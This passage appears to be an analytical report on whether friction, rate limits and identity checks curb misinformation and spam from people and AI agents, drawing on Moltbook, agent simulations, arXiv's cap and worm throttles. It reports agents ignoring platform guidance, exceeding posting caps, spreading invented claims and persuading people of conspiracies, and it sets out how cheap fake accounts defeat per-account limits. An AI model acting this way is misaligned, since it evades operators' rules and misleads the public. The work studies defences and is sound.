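Much of the friction that slows people would barely slow an AI agent, because it does not get bored or embarrassed and an extra click takes it almost no effort. But a language model may follow a prompt to reconsider a post, since the prompt is text it can read. Whether an agent refrains from posting therefore depends largely on its instructions and on whether the platform enforces limits.

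The best field evidence comes from Moltbook, which rewrote its agents' instructions several times in early 2026. Activity changed sharply around some of the rewrites, but other events could explain much of the change. In laboratory tests, asking models to consider accuracy made them somewhat better at judging claims, but the effect on what they shared was much less consistent.

### Effort, beliefs and reputation in software

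Guriev and colleagues found that prompts could reduce people's sharing by adding effort, changing their beliefs about a post, or making them care more about their reputation.

For an agent, effort means computing time, which its operator pays for. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week, waking each one about every 20 minutes. When the agents reached the site's rate limits, they produced no visible output, but their sessions kept starting on schedule. The limits held without discouraging further attempts, whereas a person who got an error message every 20 minutes would probably give up for the day.

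Moltbook also makes agents solve an arithmetic problem, hidden in garbled text, before a post becomes visible. They have five minutes, and ten failures lead to suspension. Many people would find this too tedious to do for every post, but a capable language model can do it indefinitely, so the puzzle mainly stops simple scripts that cannot read it. A waiting period that the server enforces slows both people and agents, because more computing power does not shorten it.

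Agents' beliefs can change a great deal, in either direction. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had some agents promote 540 invented claims to other agents that had not been told to favour them. The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a shared simulated web. In the worst case, 96.0% of those other agents accepted the claims. Countermeasures cut acceptance from 84.4% to as little as 27.8%, and refuting a specific claim worked better than general precautions. By comparison, offering people fact-checks lowered their average belief in false tweets by only about 6 percentage points.

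In the experiment, acceptance of the claims barely fell after the agents promoting them stopped, because their articles and the other agents' memories remained. A delay can help among people because a rumour goes stale, but it may help much less among agents that keep finding the same claim through search. The experiment does not show how willing agents are to share, because any agent that accepted a claim automatically published an article supporting it.

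Deleting repeated claims can also change agents' beliefs. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) reports that deletion helped agents answer correctly after others had falsely claimed that someone was travelling all week. In a second task, deletion reduced the rate at which agents repeated their original choice from 82% to 60% when a better option existed, and from 97% to 55% when the original choice was as good as any other. Deletion therefore changed agents' decisions without specifically correcting the bad ones.

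Concern for reputation has the weakest counterpart in AI agents. An agent can respond to other users' opinions only if it checks them and its instructions give it a reason to respond. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) studied 1.3 million Moltbook posts and found that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. The ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. The agents' owners could still worry about their own reputations, but 71.1% of their linked X accounts had a default picture and no description.

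### Six changes to Moltbook's instructions

Agents on Moltbook regularly download a checklist from the site and carry it out step by step. A second file describes what they can do there, and a third, added in early 2026, sets limits. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes across 41 archived copies of these files and compared activity in the week before each change with the week after, though they had only four days of data after the last one.

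| Date (2026) | Change | Activity before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Check the site every 30 minutes, not every 4 hours | Posts with any comment: 90.1% → 32.0% |
| 8 February | New agents limited to 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community in their first 24 hours | First-day posts and comments per agent: 32.91 → 3.96 |
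| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there per day: 24,055 → 4,167 |
| 25 February | Puzzle before posts become visible, and looser rules on following | Posts per day: 12,176 → 31,629 |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with a rule against posting "just because it's been a while" | Posts per day: 33,868 → 17,616 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints change agents' behaviour immediately, but that agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist. Their figures only partly support this conclusion.

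The comment limit was the simplest hard constraint, and it had no visible effect. The four accounts that flooded the site with comments on 5 February did so five days after the limit appeared in the instructions, so the site cannot have been enforcing it on them. The archived files record the wording of each rule but not whether the server enforced it. An unenforced rate limit depends on agents following the instructions, so it will not restrain a script that never reads them.

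The caps on new agents coincided with an 88% fall in their first-day activity. Nearly all of the fall was in comments, which dropped from about 29 per new agent to 0.4. Posts fell only from 3.78 to 3.57, above the limit of three, so some agents must have exceeded it. Comments across the site fell at about the same time, from a peak of 2.2 million in one day between 4 and 6 February to under 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February. The caps did not apply to established accounts, so they cannot explain all of the sitewide drop, and whatever else caused it probably reduced new agents' comments too.

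The 83% fall in cryptocurrency posts is also misleading. These posts made up 40.5% of the main community before the rule and 35.7% afterwards, which implies that all other posts there fell by about 79%. If cryptocurrency posts had fallen at the same rate, about 5,100 a day would have remained, not 4,167. The rule therefore coincided with about 18% fewer cryptocurrency posts than the general decline alone would have left.

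The puzzle may have worked better than Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest. They judged it a failure because posts more than doubled and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. But the share of posts that passed verification fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, and the number of verified posts rose only 19%, from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day. If unverified posts stayed hidden, as the rule intended, readers saw little of the surge. The researchers do not report how much of the visible content was spam. The puzzle may also have begun earlier than the archived files suggest, because some posts already had verified status before 25 February.

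### What soft guidance did

For weeks, Moltbook encouraged agents in its reference file to upvote helpful posts, but they rarely did. The March checklist made upvoting an explicit step and made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority, but neither change made much difference in the four days the researchers could observe. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. Post authors took part in 12.7% of threads after the change, compared with 13.1% before.

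The 48% fall in posts is more striking. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute it directly to the rule against posting just because some time has passed, which they count among the hard constraints. But the rule is closer to a prompt than to a cap, because it set no limit on posts and was only an instruction to agents to reconsider whether they had anything to post. If the rule caused the fall, an instruction alone can reduce agents' activity far more than accuracy reminders reduced people's sharing of misinformation on Facebook and Twitter.

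The study cannot establish that friction caused the fall in posting, because the new checklist changed the order of tasks, the voting rules and the following rules at the same time. Posting also fell from an unusually high level, and at 17,616 posts a day it was still well above the 12,176 a day before the February surge.

Similar problems affect all six comparisons. There was no comparison group, because every agent received the same files. Four of the five gaps between consecutive changes were shorter than a week, so the week-long windows overlap. The first change also fell on the day the site went offline after its security breach.

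Researchers also cannot tell which accounts read the instructions. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) notes that Moltbook does not verify whether an agent is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. If scripts wrote many of the posts, the figures would understate how much a rule affected the agents that read it.

A platform could easily run a much better test. Because agents download their instructions from its server, it could give a new rule to a random half of them and compare the two groups. It could also enforce a limit on some agents and only state it to others, which would separate the effect of enforcing the limit from the effect of stating it.

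### Asking agents to consider accuracy

Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025), in *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, tested accuracy prompts on groups of four agents. Each group played either all Democrats or all Republicans and discussed whether a political news item was true. A prompt to reflect on accuracy raised the proportion of correct final answers by 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model and the party. Even with the prompt, two of the three models were right only 45% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. The models were older, and the experiment measured whether agents judged the news correctly, not whether they shared it.

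Sharing is the subject of *MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025), which simulates a social network where agents can like, share, comment on or report posts. One post in ten was false. The researchers tried three kinds of fact-checking, with instructions that drew agents' attention to possible falsehoods. In one setting, agents could attach corrections to posts and rate one another's corrections. In another, a separate AI model reviewed posts and removed those it was confident were false. The third setting combined the two. The published counts give these numbers of shares per 100 posts:

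| Setting | GPT-4o, true posts | GPT-4o, false posts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, true posts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, false posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fact-checking | 19 | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| Agents' corrections | 18 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Separate AI fact-checker | 186 | 69 | 172 | 22 |
| Both | 67 | 14 | 75 | 0 |

Without fact-checking, both models shared true posts several times as often as false ones, while people in the survey by Guriev and colleagues shared both about equally often. But the models' false-post rates are based on very few shares. GPT-4o's rate of 4 per 100 comes from two shares of 50 posts.

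Fact-checking had no consistent effect. When agents' corrections were the only check, GPT-4o shared about as much as before, while Claude shared less of everything. When a separate AI did the checking, both models shared far more, including more false posts. Among people, offers of fact-checks reduced sharing of both true and false posts, partly because of the added effort. Agents do not tire in this way, and they may have taken a fact-checker as a sign that posts were safe to share. That explanation is a guess, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the instructions' wording from that of the other changes in each setting.

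Other models share falsehoods readily. In *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models* (2025), adding a picture to a news item raised models' sharing rate by 14.5% on average for false items and 5.3% for true ones. So an agent that is more cautious than people in one setting can be careless in another.

Direct instructions to be truthful seem more promising when the model itself writes the content. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) describes experiments in which models tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less persuasive, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused the task. But a model that refuses to write a false argument may still forward one that someone else wrote.

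Nobody seems to have measured whether an accuracy instruction reduces what deployed agents share. Wilson and colleagues came close when they told two of their Moltbook agents to check each action for accuracy, safety and validity before taking it, but they recorded the agents' style and choice of topics, not whether their posts were true. The two agents showed no consistent difference in post length or in the number of communities they joined.

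### What simulated users can show

Researchers also use language models to simulate human users, which would be a cheap way to test friction before trying it on a real network. But simulated users are poorly suited to testing accuracy prompts, because their sharing matches their beliefs much more consistently than people's does.

Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, gave models the profiles of 1,571 people who had answered surveys on misinformation and asked them to answer as those people would. The correlation between believing a false claim and being willing to share it ranged from 0.34 to 0.61 among the real respondents and from 0.74 to 0.96 in the simulated answers. An accuracy prompt works mainly on people who would share a claim they already doubt, and few simulated users would do that. The models' answers also barely depended on information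 about each person's social network, though that information helped predict the real answers.

Simulations do better on some other questions. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) tested three ways of increasing engagement with verified news on 13,835 simulated users. The researchers compared one of these with an experiment on people, and the effects went in the same direction. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), six models predicted how 391 people would change their views after reading Reddit comments. Five showed no systematic bias when given each person's real starting view. The researchers conclude that simulations without realistic starting views are unreliable, and that most simulations of social media lack them.

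Results also depend heavily on the simulation's settings. In *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents* (Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a rumour reached between 0% and 83% of the agents, depending on the network, the agents' personalities and the rules for passing it on. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) tests six changes, including hiding like and share counts, to a simulated platform where agents can post, repost and follow one another. No published simulation with language-model agents appears to have tested a cap on reshares or a delay before resharing.

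Testing friction in a simulation would show more about agents than about people, because a simulated agent with the same model and prompt as a deployed one should make the same choices, at least on average. Deployed agents also have memories, tools and owners who step in, so the simulation would need to include these too.

### A few readers that always forward

Agents will often share networks with people, and a handful of them can undo a cap that works on people alone. In the earlier example, each chat had 50 readers with a 2% chance of forwarding a message, and a cap of one chat per forward held the reproduction number at one. If *a* of the readers are agents that forward with probability *q*, the number becomes:

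reproduction number = chats per forward × [(50 − *a*) × 0.02 + *a* × *q*]

Suppose two readers in every chat are agents that always forward. With forwarding capped at one chat, each sharer would lead to an average of 2.96 new sharers, 0.96 from the 48 people and two from the agents. By the fourth round there would be about 77 new sharers instead of one. The cap cannot go any lower without banning forwarding altogether. A prompt aimed at people would not help much either, because even if it stopped all of them from forwarding, each sharer would still lead to two new ones through the agents.

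Real agents do not forward everything. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured how often a small open model, Mistral 7B, shared four political posts when instructed to maximise engagement. They varied how many accounts the agent followed and how many of those had shared the post. If one of three accounts had shared it, the agent shared a post supporting gun ownership 82% of the time, and each of the others at most 23% of the time. If two of ten had shared it, the agent almost never did. Putting these rates into the example gives:

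| How often the two agents forward | Reproduction number |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.96 |
| 1% (two of ten contacts have shared) | 0.98 |
| 2% (same as people) | 1.00 |
| 23% (one of three, highest of the other posts) | 1.42 |
| 82% (one of three, gun post) | 2.60 |
| Always | 2.96 |

The same model can therefore push a cascade above or below the threshold, depending on the post and on what the agent sees. A platform that tuned its cap using data on people could not predict which would happen. It could set a separate limit for agents, but that limit would have to be strict if people alone keep the number near one. Even if the two agents forwarded only one message in twenty, the number would be 1.06.

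Agents also respond to repetition much more than people on Digg did. In Baumann and Starnini's tests, the chance of sharing rose from near zero when few contacts had shared a post to near one when all of them had. In one sparse network, 1.6% of agents shared the gun post at the start, and it spread to about 73%. A cap on fan-out could therefore limit spread among such agents in two ways, by reducing the number of copies and the number of apparent endorsements. Hiding share counts might also help, but the researchers tested neither measure.

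Agents can also relay less than people do. Liu and colleagues showed the same 30 posts to 204 people and to 204 agents based on those people's profiles, and the people shared slightly more. Warnings in agents' instructions can reduce relaying much further, as in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues. If the two agents in each chat never forwarded anything, the reproduction number would be 0.96, and a cascade would average 25 sharers before dying out.

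Cautious agents, however, cannot easily make up for reckless ones. Replacing a typical person with an agent that always forwards adds 0.98 to the reproduction number, while an agent that never forwards subtracts only 0.02. A single agent that always forwards would keep the reproduction number at one even if the other 49 readers never forwarded anything. Cautious agents would make more difference if they replaced the small minority of people who do most of the resharing of misinformation, but those people may be the least likely to choose an agent that refuses to share it.

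## Can a limit on each account hold when accounts are cheap?

One operator can have many accounts, so a limit on each account doesn't cap what the operator can do in total. It only makes abuse more expensive, currently by a few euros on most large platforms. Limits work better where accounts are hard to get, or where a site applies them to each operator, person or payment instead of each account.

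Computer scientists call using many accounts to escape a per-account limit a *Sybil attack*, after a 1973 book about a woman said to have many personalities.

### The price of a million views

Suppose a platform lets each account post 50 times a day, and each post gets 100 views. An account can then collect 5,000 views a day, so an operator who wants a million needs 200 accounts. If the platform halves the cap to 25 posts, the operator needs 400. In general:

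accounts needed = views wanted per day ÷ (posts allowed per day × views per post)

How much this matters depends on the price of an account. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, regularly tests how well platforms resist paid manipulation. For the 2025 test, reported in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought fake likes, comments, shares, views and followers for 126 posts on seven platforms. They recorded what fake accounts cost, how much of the engagement remained after four weeks, and how many of the accounts that delivered it were gone after five weeks.

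| Platform | Price of one account | Price of 200 | Accounts removed | Engagement remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | €0.008 | €1.60 | 22% | 84% |
| X | €0.013 | €2.60 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | €0.067 | €13.40 | 55% | 56% |
| TikTok | €0.072 | €14.40 | 4% | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) |
| Facebook | €0.086 | €17.20 | 39% | 79% |
| Bluesky | €0.116 | €23.20 | 55% | 100% |
| VKontakte | €0.715 | €143.00 | 96% | 70% |

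Halving the cap would cost the operator in the example another €2.60 on X, or €143 on VKontakte, a Russian social network. New accounts have few followers, so 100 views per post may be too high an estimate. At five views per post, the operator would need 4,000 accounts, which would still cost only €52 on X.

Other data also suggest that accounts are cheap. Most platforms text a code to check that a new account has a real phone number, and sellers offer numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduces an index that tracks the price of these verifications on more than 500 platforms. The average was 10 US cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok and $1.02 for WhatsApp, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely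 trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

Operators can automate account registration. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built software that registered accounts on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the automated accounts immediately, so platforms can make this harder.

### When the cost is enough to deter

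An operator who hopes to make money will stop when accounts cost more than they bring in. That depends on how long each account survives as well as on its price:

cost per view = price of an account ÷ (posts per day × views per post × days before removal)

Suppose a spammer earns €1 for every 10,000 views, and the platform removes each account after one day. Under a cap of 50 posts a day, the spammer needs two accounts to get 10,000 views. Two accounts cost 2.6 cents on X, so the spam is very profitable, but they cost €1.43 on VKontakte, so the spammer loses money. To make the same spam unprofitable, X would have to cut the cap to one post a day, when 10,000 views would require 100 accounts and cost €1.30.

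Accounts usually last much longer than a day. If X removed accounts at a steady rate, a loss of 82% in five weeks would be about 5% a day. An operator with 200 accounts would need about ten new ones each day, which would cost 13 cents in total. The average account would last about 20 days, and even under a cap of one post a day, 10,000 views would cost only 6.5 cents. On VKontakte, an average life of about 11 days would lower the cost under the 50-post cap to 13 cents, and the spam would be profitable there too.

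Accounts that post 50 times a day would probably be easier to spot than those in the NATO test, where some 30,000 accounts delivered about 100,000 likes, comments and other actions, an average of 3.3 each. Their total activity was higher because the sellers also used them for other customers. Still, a purchase spread this thinly would fit within almost any rate limit a platform could impose on ordinary users.

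Platforms are removing more of the fake accounts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024) found that they had removed an average of 15% after four weeks in the 2024 test (the later report puts it at 13%). In 2025, the average was 50.4% after five weeks. Sellers also delivered more slowly, supplying about 76.5% of the engagement within three days of the purchase, down from 96% the year before.

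But removing an account does not necessarily remove the engagement it supplied. VKontakte deleted 96% of the accounts, yet 70% of the engagement they and others had supplied stayed up. When most of the engagement arrives within three days, an account deleted in the fourth week has usually already supplied it. A platform could make each removal more effective by also deleting the account's votes, shares and comments, and by recalculating the rankings they affected.

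Platforms can also give new accounts a low cap and raise it as the accounts build up a record, as Moltbook tried to do with its limits for an agent's first 24 hours. An operator who wants a higher cap then has to buy older accounts or wait. Buyers already pay more for accounts with this kind of trust. On all four platforms where Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues could compare prices, accounts ready to run advertisements cost more than ordinary ones, with the largest gap on YouTube.

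### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, has introduced a per-account limit because of AI. From 1 October 2026, each person may submit two papers per calendar month and have no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026) writes in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and volunteer moderators restrained the few who far exceeded it. Boboris calls the new rule a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

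The site received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. In October, the first month of the cap, it received 42,152, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

That is a 4.4% increase in a month, but it does not show that the cap failed. Submissions had grown by an average of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years, so that trend alone would have brought October to about 41,500. arXiv's staff also said, in a post quoted by Price (2018) in *Preprints*, that they typically see a spike in spring and another in fall. Without the cap, October might have reached 42,000 or 46,000, and nobody can tell which from the total.

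The total also mixes people the cap restrains with people it does not affect. If heavy submitters sent 3,000 fewer papers in October and everyone else sent 4,789 more, the total would still rise by the 1,789 that arXiv recorded, even though the cap had worked on the people it was meant for.

A better test would follow the people who submitted more than two papers in September 2026 and count their submissions in October. Their numbers would probably fall even without a cap, because few people have two exceptionally busy months in a row. arXiv could allow for this by measuring how far the numbers fell in October 2025 for people who had submitted more than two papers that September. If the fall was much larger in 2026, the cap would be the likely reason. arXiv should also check whether the missing papers were submitted under a co-author's name.

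Delays and moderators' workload are more useful measures of arXiv's cap than the number of papers submitted. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks, as Gault (2026) reports. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers. If that ratio fell, the cap could be helping even while submissions grew.

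The rule counts only the person who submits a paper, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns. Four co-authors could submit eight papers a month this way. arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, and Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, points out that the same advice works for a paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale. Counting every co-author would close this loophole, but a student could then be blocked from submitting a paper because a prolific supervisor had already reached the limit.

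But arXiv accounts are harder to replace than X accounts. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author; before then, an academic email address was enough. In May, arXiv announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. An operator who wanted 200 submitters would need 200 endorsements or 200 existing authors willing to risk a ban. The cap may hold quite well against one person with a fast AI system, but less well against an organised group.

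### Counting operators

If an operator's 200 accounts share one allowance of 50 posts a day, buying more accounts doesn't let the operator post more. The difficulty is telling which accounts belong to the same operator, as it was with the cryptocurrency campaign on Moltbook.

Sites can look for shared payment details, devices and network addresses, or for accounts that act in coordination. To do this they must collect and compare information that users may have good reason to keep apart. A teacher with a separate account for political posts might not want any company to connect the two. Mistakes are also likely, because hundreds of students on one campus network could look like a single operator.

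Rented accounts are a serious weakness of per-account limits, because each comes with its owner's device and payment details. They may still be detectable if they all promote the same message at about the same time. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues recommend looking for such patterns across whole conversations instead of judging one post at a time. Even if AI agents vary the wording, the accounts must still serve the operator's purpose, so some common pattern is likely to remain.

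### Checking identities

Identity checks tie an account to a phone number, an official document or a face. The phone check is the weakest, but it gives the best evidence on cost because its price varies widely between countries. Each phone verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, compared with $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. At those prices, 200 accounts would cost $986 in Japan and $20 in the United Kingdom. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification, though the comparison does not separate the effects of the two.

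One country's rules have little effect on a global platform, because an operator can register accounts wherever it is cheapest. Roozenbeek says most people would not notice if a Facebook account registered in Russia posted about an American election. Operators have more reason to buy local phone numbers for WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see them. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, but did not rise for Facebook or Instagram.

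Checking official documents makes accounts more expensive for an operator, but it also takes more privacy from users. Someone must hold records that connect names to accounts, and a leak or a government demand could expose a whistleblower or a dissident. A site can reduce this risk by having an outside company do the check and pass on only the result, although that company still knows who applied.

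A check at registration also doesn't show who uses the account later. The security company DomainTools, in *SecuritySnack*, describes sellers of accounts that have already passed an identity check. Repeating the check periodically would make this trade harder, because the original owner would have to be available each time. But an owner can agree to that for a fee, so repeated checks would make accounts more expensive to rent rather than prevent renting.

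Governments can also act against the sellers. After Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, sellers suspended verifications with Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept offering numbers from other countries. Payments are hard to trace, and when analysts at Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit examined ten cryptocurrency payments from the NATO test, they could reliably link only four to the seller.

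### One account for each person

To stop people from opening several accounts, a site needs to know only that each account belongs to a different person, not what their names are. An issuer, such as a government office, can check each person once and give them a digital credential. The holder can then use cryptography to prove to a site that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. The proof produces a code that is always the same for that person on that site, so a second account would produce the same code and the site could reject it. Other sites would see different codes and could not link the accounts.

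This protects privacy better than sending a passport photo to every site, but the issuer still has to make sure nobody enrols twice. That may mean keeping identity records or scanning faces or irises. People without documents could lose access, and a dishonest issuer could enrol people who don't exist.

Such a system would limit the supply of accounts to the number of people, whereas sellers can now always make more. Accounts might still be cheap, because someone who never uses a site loses nothing by renting out their place on it, and 200 willing people are not hard to find in a city. A permanent ban would make renting riskier for the owner, since a person with only one credential cannot start again. Extending the ban to sites the owner cares about would make it riskier still, but sites would then have to share information that the separate codes are designed to keep apart.

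### Identifiers for agents

Proving that an account belongs to a person does not prevent the person from handing it to software. A system of registered identifiers would instead require agents to identify themselves as agents. Each agent would attach a digital signature to every post or request, and a registry would record which operator the signature belongs to. Sites could then apply one limit to all of an operator's agents combined.

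Moltbook has a simple version of this, since each agent is linked to its owner's account on X. But X accounts sell for about a cent, so the number of linked accounts is a poor guide to the number of owners. A registry depends on checking who operators are, so it has the same problems as the identity checks described above. It would also hold a sensitive list of who runs which agents. To protect most operators, the registry could show sites a pseudonym for each one and reveal the name only after a serious complaint. Sites could still count each operator's agents together.

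An operator could rent another operator's registration, but the two would then share one allowance, and the owner might face the consequences of what the renter's agents did. It would usually be easier to skip registration and run the agent through an ordinary human account. Identifiers can therefore make honest operators easier to count, but they will not restrain dishonest ones unless unregistered accounts have their own limits.

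### Deposits and fees

A deposit raises the price of an account directly. Suppose every new account requires a €10 deposit, which the owner gets back after a year of good behaviour and loses if the platform removes the account for abuse. At X's removal rate of 82%, an operator would expect to lose €8.20 per account, or €1,640 on 200 accounts, compared with the €2.60 that 200 accounts cost now. At TikTok's rate of 4%, the expected loss on 200 accounts would be only €80. So a deposit works best on platforms that already detect abuse well. It would also punish innocent users whose accounts the platform removed by mistake.

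Deposits discourage account renting, because an owner who could lose €10 will want a stranger to pay at least that much in advance. They also reduce privacy, since most payment methods reveal a name.

If a platform charges a fee for each post, it doesn't need to count accounts. At one cent per post, 10,000 posts cost €100 whether they come from one account or from 200, so there is nothing to gain from renting more accounts. Proposals to charge for email relied on the same principle. The spammer in the earlier example earned one cent per post, so any higher fee would make the spam unprofitable. But if the platform gave each account ten free posts a day to spare ordinary users, 1,000 accounts could again publish 10,000 posts a day without paying the fee, and on X those accounts would cost €13.

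A small fee would do little against a well-funded campaign. In a separate part of the NATO test, the researchers ran advertisements from purchased fake accounts and got 206,234 views for €130, or about six cents per 100 views. Anyone willing to pay that much would hardly be deterred by a fee of one cent for a post that 100 people see.

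## What have speed limits done in older automated systems?

Engineers and regulators have put speed limits on software for decades. The limits worked best when harmful programs had to act much faster than ordinary ones, when nearly every machine or market had the same limit, and when someone could use the extra time to respond. In tests, a limit on new connections stopped fast computer worms within seconds. A proposed charge on email would have blocked some ordinary senders as well as spammers. China withdrew a rule for halting stock trading after four trading days because it seemed to speed up the selling.

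Programs produced much or all of the activity in all three cases, so these cases are a closer guide to AI agents than human sharing is.

### A throttle for computer worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine with little or no human help. In 2003, a worm called Slammer infected an estimated 75,000 machines in 30 minutes, much faster than anyone could write and distribute a defence. *Throttling Viruses* (2002), by the Hewlett-Packard researcher Williamson, had already proposed slowing worms automatically. Williamson had noticed that a healthy computer mostly reconnects to machines it has contacted recently, while an infected one tries to reach as many different machines as it can.

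*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working throttle that keeps a list of up to five machines the computer has recently contacted. Connections to these machines go through at once. When the list is full, a connection to any other machine joins a queue. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the front of the queue and replaces the oldest entry on the list with that connection's destination. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connections.

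In ordinary use, a computer rarely connects to more than one new machine a second, so the queue stays short. A web page that draws on four unfamiliar servers might finish loading about three seconds late. Because the throttle delays connections before it blocks any, a small mistake does the user little harm. The researchers tried it on colleagues' computers and on recorded traffic from the company's network, and it did not flag any legitimate traffic as a worm. But these were early trials at a single company.

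A fast worm fills the queue almost immediately:

| Program | New connections attempted per second | Time until blocked | Connections that got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 seconds | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.34 seconds | 2 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 seconds | 1 |
| Nimda (real worm) | 120 | 0.25 seconds | 1 |
| Slammer (real worm) | 850 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |

Each second, the queue grows by the number of attempts minus the one the throttle releases. At 20 attempts a second it should fill in 100 ÷ 19 = 5.3 seconds, close to the measured time. At two attempts a second it would take 100 seconds, and at one it would never fill. A worm that slow could try 86,400 machines a day without setting off the block. It would still be 120 times slower than Nimda, so people would have more time to write a defence.

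Partial deployment was a bigger weakness. On a test network of 16 computers without the throttle, Nimda infected every machine in just over 20 minutes. Installing the throttle on a quarter or half of them made little difference to that time. With three-quarters throttled, the worm reached only about half the machines in 20 minutes and had not reached all of them after 70. With every machine throttled, it could not spread. Lower levels of deployment did reduce the worm's traffic, which can overload a network by itself. Traffic dropped by about a quarter when a quarter of the machines had the throttle, and by more than half when half did.

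Brumley, Liu and colleagues (2005), in *Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies*, explain why coverage matters so much. Even if throttled machines send nothing, the rest continue at full speed, so:

slowdown = 1 ÷ share of machines without the throttle

Installing the throttle on half the machines slows a worm by a factor of two, and installing it on 90% slows the worm by a factor of ten. Owners also have little reason to install it, because it restricts only what leaves their machine. It helps protect other computers but doesn't make their own less likely to catch a worm.

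A central server can avoid this problem. *Virus throttling instant messaging* examined users' contact lists and concluded that throttling would greatly reduce the effects of malicious software on a messaging service. The operator could install the throttle on its own server, which would be fairly easy and require nothing from users.

### Sending limits and postage for email

Williamson also adapted the throttle to email, because a virus sends messages much faster than a user does, and to different addresses. Spam has a similar pattern. At one large British internet provider in 2004, machines that spammers had hijacked sent an average of 21,000 emails a day. Of about 50,000 other customers, 93.5% sent fewer than 60 a day.

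A limit of 2,000 emails a day would have cut a typical hijacked machine's output by about 90% and affected well under 1% of ordinary customers. But a spammer could restore the original volume by hijacking ten times as many machines, much as an operator can evade a per-account limit by creating many accounts (a Sybil attack).

In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for every email, rather than charging a fee. In the best-known version, hashcash, the computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a number it can change into a string of text. It tries different numbers until a standard formula turns the string into a code that begins with enough zeros. This takes many attempts, but the recipient can check the result almost instantly. Someone who writes a few emails a day would hardly notice the delay, while a spammer would run out of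 computing time.

Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They first considered a spammer who buys 100 computers, each costing about $1 a day to run, and wants to make a profit of $100 a day. Each computer would then have to bring in $2 a day. Spammers had at one time charged advertisers as much as 0.1 cents per email, and at that price $2 takes 2,000 emails. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the puzzle would have to take 43.2 seconds to hold each computer to 2,000 emails a day.

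The going rate in 2004 was much lower, about 0.005 cents per email, and at that price a 2.2-second puzzle would have been enough. But Laurie and Clayton expected the price to rise if spam became harder to send. About one spam email in 33,000 led to a sale, so an advertiser paying 0.1 cents per email would spend about $33 per sale. Some advertisers could have afforded that, since a mortgage lead was worth $50 and a mobile phone sale about $85.

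They then considered a spammer who hijacks computers and therefore pays nothing for the calculations. Spammers were sending about 47 billion emails a day worldwide. If they controlled a million machines, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 emails a day, with a puzzle that took 346 seconds to solve. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so it would have spent almost six hours a day on puzzles.

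Laurie and Clayton compared both limits with what the British provider's customers actually sent:

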